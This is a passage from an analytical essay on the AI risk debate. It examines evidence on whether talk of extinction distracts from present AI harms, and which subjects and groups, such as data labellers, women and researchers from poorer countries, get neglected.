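| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven effects on people's views of immediate harms were also positive, though most of the six were too small to distinguish from zero. If the headlines had distracted people from those harms, the seven effects should have been mostly negative. In every group, participants in the June experiment thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about equal impact.

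The exception deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted P value only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. We would expect lower ratings if talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, since a biased loan decision may seem minor next to the end of humanity.

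The effect did not appear in the larger June experiment. Judging by the unadjusted P value of 0.45, the true effect there could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the one in May, at least for those participants. But half of the people in May were British, while everyone in June was American. Each person in May also rated only one randomly chosen immediate harm, while those in June rated them all. The fall in May may have been due to chance, but another British experiment would be worth running.

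A more basic limitation is that ratings don't force a choice. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a minister with one slot in the legislative timetable has to leave something out. Participants also answered after seeing five headlines once, and years of coverage might affect them differently. The reported test covers only whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, so it can't settle Yudkowsky's complaint that smaller harms draw attention away from extinction.

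Hoes's own summary was more cautious than the title. She told the University of Zurich's news service, in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that talk of distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

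### News coverage

Suppose that newspapers publish 100 articles about AI in a month, 20 of them about present harms. A new chatbot then causes a surge of interest, and the next month they publish 600, 60 of them about present harms. The share of articles about present harms has halved, from 20 to 10 percent, but their number has tripled. Critics of extinction talk can cite the share and their opponents the number, but the distraction argument depends on how many articles about present harms newspapers would have published that month if nobody had mentioned extinction. If they would have published 90, talk of extinction reduced coverage of present harms by 30 articles, even though that coverage grew overall.

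A similar surge followed the release of ChatGPT. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after the release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The proportion with at least one passage about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, so the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377.

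Two annotators then read 400 sentences from those passages, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after it. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to particular uses of AI, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Very broad or unspecified threats also became more common.

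| Share of danger-related sentences | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the source of danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Of which broad or unspecified threats | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |
| Remainder | 15–22% | 36–37% |

(The ranges span the two annotators' results, and the last row is calculated by subtraction.) Vague alarm and specific worries therefore grew together, so alarm is unlikely to have displaced everything else, though it could still have slowed the growth of specific worries. The data end on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so they include the reaction to the March open letter calling for a pause but almost none of the reaction to the statement.

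A comparison between regions also gives little support to the distraction argument. In the sample that Allaham and colleagues collected, European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned extinction most. European outlets also wrote about societal risks, such as job losses and deception, slightly more than the world average (52.2 percent versus 50.6), while Middle Eastern outlets wrote about them less than those in any other region (43 percent). The comparison shows no consistent trade-off, but it is weak evidence because regions differ in so many other ways.

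A better test would compare two groups of newspapers whose coverage of present harms had been rising at the same rate before one group gave much more space than the other to a warning about extinction.

| Monthly articles on present harms | Before the warning | After the warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers that covered it heavily | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Newspapers that barely covered it | 20 | 60 | +40 |

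Coverage of present harms rose in both groups, but the newspapers that wrote a lot about extinction published ten fewer articles on those harms than we would expect from the trend at the other newspapers. That would be evidence of crowding out if nothing else explained the difference. Editors who like stories about extinction might have less interest in discrimination anyway. Researchers could reduce this problem by looking for chance events that affected coverage of the warning, such as a plane crash that pushed it off the front page in one country but not in its neighbour.

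Research on other subjects shows that attention can be studied over time. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022) examined Twitter discussions of climate change from 2019 to 2021 to see how the pandemic affected them. Nobody seems to have published a similar test for AI harms, though the 2023 open letter, the extinction statement and the attack on Hugging Face all have exact dates that such a test could use.

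### Funding and research posts

Some leading critics of extinction talk received larger grants after such talk became prominent. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Hanna's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI work, mostly on the technology's present effects.

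These are a few grants to well-known organisations, and foundations may have started planning them before the extinction statement. They still count against the prediction that money would quickly move away from present harms. Fear of AI in general may have made foundations more willing to fund work on all of its dangers.

Later totals are larger but harder to interpret. *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that helps people find grants, reports half a billion dollars from ten foundations for AI ethics, fairness and governance. The post counts $40 million from one funding call by Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety, so its figures can't be used to compare funding for AI ethics with funding for AI safety.

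Spending on preventing extinction may also take money from causes other than AI ethics. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on global catastrophic risks, recommended 89 organisations in 2025. About 86 percent of the money went to AI and 7 percent to biological risks, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. If the fund's donors lost interest in AI, they would more likely pay for pandemic prevention than for audits of hiring software. A public research agency, by contrast, may have to choose between AI projects on extinction and AI projects on present harms.

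The trade-off is clearest for jobs. A university that appoints a specialist in AI control can't give the same post to a specialist in discrimination, and a doctoral student can write only one thesis. But the number of posts has grown along with the field, and figures showing which posts replaced which are hard to find.

*Brainrot* (2026) suggests that companies and academics neglect some present harms for reasons unrelated to extinction. Its examples are addiction to chatbots and deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they leave the work to AI. Two of its five explanations are regulation and ease of detection. Companies work on discrimination and hate speech partly because breaking the law could lead to fines, and a harmful image is easier to identify than a disputed factual claim. The paper leaves testing these explanations to others. If they are right, research on deskilling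 competes mainly with research on hate speech, which is also a present harm.

### Legislation and summits

The extinction statement appeared in May 2023, and the Biden administration issued its executive order on AI five months later. The order covered dangerous capabilities, but also discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini, who had warned the same month about a shift in legislative attention, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, election interference and transparency. Few of these became law, but their introduction suggests that legislators were not thinking only about extinction.

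The Bletchley summit that November is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with extinction or catastrophe, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were already handling those problems, and that a global summit should discuss dangers that cross borders. That division of labour is reasonable if the other bodies do their part, but it still left less of the summit's limited time for present harms.

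Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument himself, praised Hoes and Gilardi's paper in April 2025 and wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He considered coalitions as well as individual opinion, writing that since Biden's order, people in AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. Narayanan still thinks AI is a normal technology, so he had no stake in defending people who warn of extinction.

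Events in 2025 provide a rough test of the argument. If talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, those harms should get more attention when such talk declines. Brookings describes how policymakers turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit in February, after emphasising AI safety at the two previous summits. But Trump had already revoked Biden's AI order in January, Britain's safety institute announced in February that it would not focus on bias, and in November the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk systems. Both existential risk and present harms lost priority to security and economic competition.

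The change of government in Washington explains much of this, so 2025 is far from a clean experiment. But it does show that the two concerns can decline together, as one would expect if officials see them as parts of a single case for regulation.

### Which messages make people act

Some campaigners who want to prevent extinction have concluded that they should talk about it less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages addressed each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose which would make them most likely, and which least likely, to take action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

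A message's theme mattered more than its style. Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children came second, and their scores varied least. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who placed it fourth.

Mental health also scored poorly, but largely because of a single message about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme would have scored about average. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written sentence can change a theme's score a lot, and this could have affected the score for existential risk too.

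Another limitation of the method is that it only compares messages, so existential risk could come last even if it persuaded many people to act. It also relies on respondents' predictions of their own behaviour. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore produce fewer petitions than its score suggests.

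Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, have a stake in the result because they are campaigning. They say openly that they want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. They take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to do badly in the message test. But they had already argued that people avoid thinking about death and struggle with abstract threats, and they say the test validates that argument.

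Trippenbach's team also looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, and otherwise stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after news reports about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. The team acknowledges that search data are volatile. Still, a present harm seems to have drawn attention to regulation when warnings about extinction had not.

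Their strategy is to build support by focusing on everyday harms, then use it to pass measures that also reduce catastrophic risk. Independent audits, safety tests before release and legal liability could protect a teenager from a manipulative chatbot and also help catch a system that its makers can't control. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment". They accept that the strategy could fail, for example if governments set an age limit for chatbots and the public lost interest.

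## Which subjects and people are left out, and is the exclusion systematic?

The campaigners who tested 18 messages about AI chose six themes, none of which was AI's use of energy and water, the people who label its training data or the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally. A campaign can leave a subject out for tactical reasons, but critics of the AI debate usually make the stronger claim that some subjects and people persistently get less attention than they deserve. Testing that claim requires a standard for how much attention would be reasonable, and evidence about why the actual amount is lower.

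### Four neglected subjects

Whether a subject is left out can be judged against public concern, researchers' concern or the number of people affected, and the results often differ. The table compares the news articles Allaham and colleagues studied with the single greatest worries of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed.

| Subject | Share of news articles on AI harm, 2022–2024 | Researchers who named it as their main worry, 2024 |
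|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.9% | 1.3%, plus 1.4% for energy and resources |
| Concentration of power | Not measured | 3.9% |
| Data workers | No separate count | No separate category |
| Moral status of AI systems | No separate count | No separate category |

Environmental cost gets much less attention than the level of public concern would suggest. In a poll by AP-NORC (2025) and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, EPIC, 72 percent of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact. EPIC (2025) reports that 41 percent were very or extremely concerned, compared with 29 percent for meat production and 23 percent for air travel. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 in which 65 percent opposed an AI data centre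 in their community, mostly because of electricity costs and water use.

News outlets seldom connect AI with the climate. *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026) searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets for January 2025 to June 2026. About 10 percent of stories mentioned AI, about 2 percent covered climate change and about 0.05 percent mentioned both. So about 0.5 percent of AI stories mentioned climate change, a quarter of the rate for all stories. The search would miss a story about a data centre that raises electricity bills, though, and opponents of data centres complain most about bills.

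The shortfall mostly disappears when measured against researchers' concern instead of the public's, since at most 2.7 percent of researchers named the environment or energy. Almost none of those were company employees. The public was also asked directly about the environment, which makes concern easy to express.

One reason for the thin coverage may be that companies publish so little. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) argues that AI developers stress the benefits of their products without mentioning the environmental harms, and that the data they release are often too vague to use. Some open models can still be assessed. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 21.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Generating that much would release about 8,930 tonnes of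 carbon dioxide in the United States, 750 in Sweden and 14,737 in India. Although the American figure is low enough to make the lack of attention look fairly reasonable, at roughly what 600 Americans emit in a year, it covers only one training run of one model. It excludes the electricity used every day to answer queries, including by models whose makers disclose much less.

Concentration of power has the opposite problem, because there is a decent benchmark for it but no measure of the attention it gets. More researchers named it than named existential risk (3.9 percent versus 3.4). Adding those who complained about profit-driven development or technology companies brings the total to as much as 9.2 percent, though some answers may be counted twice. Allaham's ranking does not include it. Articles about mergers or lobbying can be about power without using the word, so this subject is probably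 harder to count than extinction.

Nobody has a good figure for how many people label data. Even the World Bank's 2023 estimate for online gig work of every kind ranges from 154 million to 435 million people. In January 2023, *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. None of O'Donovan's 51 categories of worry is about data labellers. The closest is "training data", with 1.1 percent, and its sample answer is about artists and writers whose work companies copied.

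There is no usable measure of how much attention the possible moral status of AI systems deserves, because the number affected depends on the neglected question of whether any of them have experiences. If none do, the number is zero, and if some do, it could be in the millions, because companies run many copies of each model at once. Opinion polls help only a little. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, about one in five American adults thought that some AI systems were already sentient, but this doesn't show that they wanted more discussion of it. Among the researchers O'Donovan surveyed, 2 percent worried most about superintelligent or sentient systems, and 0.5 percent worried that people attribute human traits to AI too readily.

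### Who takes part

Half the world's people are women, and nearly half of all people live in countries that the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income, including India, Nigeria and Bangladesh. Bakhtiarifard's team counted papers at three leading AI conferences by the country of the authors' institutions. The table shows the results for NeurIPS, the largest of the three.

| Income group | NeurIPS papers, 2017 | NeurIPS papers, 2025 |
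|---|---|---|
| High | 93.7% | 69.5% |
| Upper-middle, including China | 5.3% | 29.4% |
| Lower-middle and low | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues write that the distribution "has only gotten more skewed in recent years", but in their own figures the high-income share falls by 24 percentage points. The share of the poorest half of the world has stayed tiny. These percentages leave out papers without an identifiable country, which made up about a fifth of the total in 2025. Even if poorer countries were twice as common among those papers as among the rest, their share would rise only to about 1.2 percent.

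The shortage of papers is less severe outside the top conferences. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), India produced 7.6 percent of English-language AI publications in computer science in 2024, more than the United States. Sub-Saharan Africa, with about 15 percent of the world's people, produced 0.8 percent. The true shares are probably higher, since the country is unknown for more than a third of publications. Most Indian work doesn't appear at NeurIPS, which could be because of the quality of the papers, a lack of computing power or the reviewers' preferences. Migration is also part of the reason, since an Indian researcher at a Californian company counts as American.

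Even research on AI fairness draws its subjects mostly from Western countries. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined papers from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in AI. Of the 128 papers that used data on people from identifiable countries, 84 percent drew only on people in Western countries and 63 percent only on Americans. At CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, 76 percent of comparable papers had only Western subjects.

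Most of the FAccT papers reused existing datasets, often American census records, American court records or a file of 1,000 German loan applicants. This makes methods easier to compare, but it limits which harms researchers notice. Septiandri and colleagues give the example of phone privacy. Designers often assume that a screen lock is enough, but in parts of South Asia a woman may be expected to let relatives use her phone, so she needs a way to hide or delete things instead.

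That study measures who the research is about, not who writes it. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (Tint, 2026) looks at authors in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. It identifies the 50 most prominent researchers for each of 15 keywords. Women made up 34 percent of researchers under the three keywords related to fairness and 18 percent under the other twelve. Researchers at Asian institutions made up 10 percent under the fairness keywords and 27 percent under the others. Only two of the 750 researchers worked in Africa.

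Tint worries that the field concentrates its diversity in fairness research. His percentages imply that about 108 of the 159 women worked outside fairness, so "concentrates" is a little strong, though he did search many more keywords outside fairness than within it. If women are more common in fairness research, and female researchers are more likely to name bias as their main worry, then women will be heard less in a debate that neglects fairness, even if nobody intends it.

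Elsewhere in AI, women's share is similar or lower. A woman was the first author on 23.2 percent of papers at the main language-processing conferences from 1979 to 2021, according to *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026). *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) reports a share of 13.9 percent at Brazil's main AI conference from 2015 to 2025. Stanford HAI found that women's share of AI authors and inventors ranged from 17.5 percent in Japan to 32.3 percent in Saudi Arabia, in data that exclude China.

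The exclusion of people who speak languages other than English is the hardest to assess, because most of the research that might detect it covers only English. The articles in Allaham's study were all in English, including those from Africa and Asia. O'Donovan's questionnaire was available only in English, and so was the material that Anthis and colleagues studied. These studies would miss a framing of AI that was common on Swahili radio or in Indonesian newspapers. Tint cites work suggesting that as few as seven languages have wide support in datasets and models, which leaves many researchers without the basic tools to study their own languages.

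Who sits on an expert panel depends on how its members are chosen. *How international are international computing conferences?* (2026) compared the committees that select papers at computer-systems conferences with the authors they accepted from 2020 to 2024. North Americans nearly always made up a larger share of the committee than of the accepted authors, and Asians a smaller share. Systems research is close to AI but separate from it, and committee members tend to be senior, so they may reflect the field as it was ten years earlier. Panels can be balanced deliberately, as the United Nations did by sex and region when it appointed a 39-member advisory body on AI in October 2023.

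Affected communities rarely have a formal place in the discussion. Trade unions made up 1 percent of commentators in CARMA's count of 2026 news. Almost all of the researchers O'Donovan surveyed agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, but only 0.1 percent named the lack of public participation as their greatest worry.

### Four tests of marginalisation

None of these low numbers is proof of systematic marginalisation, which requires a persistent shortfall for reasons other than quality or relevance. Four kinds of evidence would support it:

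- Work gets less uptake than work of equal quality by other people.
- Rules favour those who are already inside.
- People keep quiet because they expect to lose by speaking.
- The shortfall lasts for a long time.

To hold quality constant, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin had each paper at a 2017 conference on web search and data mining judged by two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by about 1.6 for famous authors and for top universities, and doubled them for top companies. The researchers found no clear effect for women. Most big AI conferences now hide the names, which should reduce this advantage, though reviewers can often find a paper online.

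Counts by country don't measure quality, so this test can't be applied to them. For women, the evidence on corresponding authorship, a later step, is encouraging. *Female participation in science in the past 125 years* (2026) compared women's share of all scientific authors with their share of corresponding authors, who usually have a leading role. Until the 1990s, there were about five more male corresponding authors per 1,000 papers than expected. Women are now slightly over-represented. The remaining gap seems to come mainly from how few women enter some fields, especially the physical sciences, and less from what happens once they publish.

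Rules that favour insiders are easier to find. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) calls for two AI ethics conferences to stop requiring authors to attend in person, because researchers from the Global South face expensive travel and complicated visa applications. The Alignment Forum admits people whom existing members already rate highly. Neither rule mentions nationality or opinion, and each has a defensible purpose, but both are harder for outsiders to meet. A rule can also favour a view directly. An anonymous former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company made it much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides. This is a single account, though it fits the company's commercial interests.

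In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a theory of self-silencing that she called the spiral of silence. In her account, people fear isolation and constantly estimate which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think their own opinion is losing ground speak less, which makes it look even rarer and discourages others who share it.

A small example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose everyone knows that 40 of 100 researchers hold a minority view, and each person speaks with a probability equal to the apparent support for their own side. On average, 16 of the 40 and 36 of the 60 speak, so the minority appears to be 31 percent. If nobody changes their mind but everyone adjusts to the new apparent share each round, the minority appears to be 23 percent after the second round and 16 percent after the third.

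Real people are much less sensitive. A 2018 meta-analysis of 66 studies by Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski found a correlation of about 0.10 between perceiving support for one's opinion and being willing to express it, which accounts for roughly 1 percent of the variation. The effect was stronger when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives. Conversations in a tight community whose members live and work together might be more like those than like arguments with strangers, but this is speculation.

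There is little direct evidence from AI. Another former OpenAI employee, who asked Transformer not to name him for fear of retaliation, said the company's review of publications affected which projects people were willing to start, because they saw no point in spending months on work if they expected a refusal. This is self-silencing out of fear of an employer rather than of social isolation. Some apparent silence does not come from fear. When David Krueger asked AI safety researchers why they avoided mainstream journals and conferences, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

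Exclusion has been more persistent for the two largest groups, women and people from poorer countries, than for the rest. Stanford HAI found that the ratio of men to women among AI authors and inventors had stayed flat since 2010 in almost every country it covered, while the field grew enormously. The share of NeurIPS papers from poorer countries was the same in 2025 as in 2017. But the share from upper-middle-income countries rose more than fivefold, almost certainly because of China. Reviewers' prejudice against outsiders can't have been strong enough to stop a country with large universities and plenty of computing power. That suggests that a lack of money and computing power explains much of the gap for the countries still missing. The gap would then be unfair in a broad sense, but it wouldn't be a judgment on anyone's ideas.

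### How science treats new ideas

A view can also be at a disadvantage because it is unfamiliar, whoever holds it. Kevin Boudreau and three colleagues tested this in a 2016 study. They ran a real grant competition at a leading medical school and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which the researchers identified by their unusual combinations of research topics.

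The reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, which counts against the simple explanation that insiders protect their own kind of work. Specialists probably see more flaws in familiar methods, which would make reviewers in an established field tough on its members as well as on newcomers.

The grant experiment can't show whether the novel proposals were as good as the others. For a partial answer, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan tracked citations to research articles published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most-cited 1 percent in the first few years, but more likely over 15 years. They also appeared in less prestigious journals than their later success would suggest, and their citation counts varied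 more, so many were rarely cited.

Citations measure influence rather than truth, and the papers come from every field of science. But if ideas about AI follow the same pattern, anyone who judges them after two or three years will undervalue the best unusual ones. In 2011, hardly anyone outside the field had heard of deep learning.

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happened in the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while researchers who had never collaborated with the scientist published more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

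Few of the stars were editing journals or sitting on grant committees when they died, so most weren't personally keeping anyone out. Outsiders seem to have stayed away by choice while the star was alive, and they stayed away longer where the star's allies controlled journals and funding. This is better evidence of self-silencing than any available on AI. It applies only loosely to AI, though, because the field's most prominent figures disagree so widely that an outsider can usually find one to side with.

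### Views that gained or lost ground

The fear that AI could cause human extinction gained attention despite being unpopular, which is evidence against the debate systematically shutting out unpopular views. Until quite recently, this fear was "very fringe" among academics, as Krueger described it. Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

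Before that change, academics probably judged the idea partly by the people and views associated with it. LessWrong published arguments about AI alongside posts on transhumanism, and Krueger wrote that some claims popular there led established researchers to regard its users as overconfident amateurs. That reaction was partly guilt by association and partly a judgment of quality. Researchers who held the view also excluded themselves, since many didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper and didn't want to learn. Private donors funded them comfortably in the meantime, while the view remained marginal in universities. Academics probably changed their minds more because AI progressed and people like Hinton were converted than because they read the old arguments more fairly.

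Neural networks were out of favor for much longer. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest kind could not learn certain basic patterns, and many researchers and funders lost interest. A small group kept working on them, and from 2004 a Canadian research institute funded Hinton and others. In 2012 their network had an error rate of 15.3 percent in the ImageNet competition, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

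For most of the four decades before that, neural networks lacked the data and chips they needed, and a reviewer who preferred methods that worked better was making a sound decision. The best evidence of bias comes from the end of the period. Early in 2012, reviewers for a leading computer-vision conference gave poor marks to a paper by Yann LeCun's group that reported record results on standard tests. Some marked it down despite these results because the method was unfashionable. LeCun withdrew the paper in protest, and a machine-learning conference accepted it the same year. One case can't show how common such bias was.

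Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, was once central to AI safety but lost ground after 2020 to experiments on real language models. Its remaining supporters can fairly say that it gets little attention and that fashion favours work with quick results. But Yudkowsky's institute, which founded the field, also turned away from it, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Prejudice is a poor explanation for the decline when the people most sympathetic to the approach moved their money elsewhere. Their judgement could still be wrong, and few researchers are left to test it.

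Sceptics of advanced AI are easy to find in the news, though they complain of neglect. O'Donovan and colleagues write that a few technology leaders and famous scientists drown out the researchers who do the work, whose views are more moderate. They cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising those methods, was one of the two witnesses who testified alongside Sam Altman at the US Senate's first big hearing on ChatGPT in May 2023. The stochastic parrots paper has thousands of citations, and half the articles in Vicsek's sample said that AI didn't work well enough.

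Both descriptions can be true. A few prominent sceptics bring their view to a large audience, while journalists don't call the typical sceptical researcher or the typical researcher who fears extinction. None of the content analyses counted sceptics as a separate group of speakers, so we don't know whether their share of quotations is smaller than their share of the profession. Their share of the profession has probably shrunk since AI began to produce original mathematics, which also gives journalists a good reason to quote the stochastic parrots argument less often.

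### Rare because weak

The simplest defence of the existing debate is that most neglected ideas deserve neglect. People remember neural networks because the approach succeeded, but they have forgotten most of the others that reviewers rejected in the same years. An argument that relies on famous vindications leaves out those forgotten approaches.

This defence is compatible with real bias. Suppose funders receive 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are good, and that they reject 90 percent of the poor ones. The table compares fair reviewers, who mistakenly reject 30 percent of the good proposals, with reviewers whose dislike of novelty makes them reject 60 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

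| Reviewers | Good proposals rejected | Poor proposals rejected | Good share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |
| Biased against novelty | 60 | 810 | 6.9% |

The bias doubles the number of good ideas that reviewers reject, which is a serious loss. But even with biased reviewers, 93 percent of rejected proposals are poor, so someone who correctly says that the system is biased may still be wrong about the merit of a particular neglected idea. Good and poor ideas can both receive little attention, and only information about quality can tell them apart. A funder could collect that information by supporting a random sample of the proposals it would normally reject and comparing their results, years later, with those of the proposals it chose.

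The defence is weaker for excluding people than for excluding theories. A worker in Nairobi who labels violent text knows things about the job that no reviewer in California can work out, and a woman who shares a phone with her family knows how a privacy setting fails. Their accounts can be mistaken or unrepresentative, but they are rare because in most cases nobody asked for them, not because somebody examined them and found them weak.
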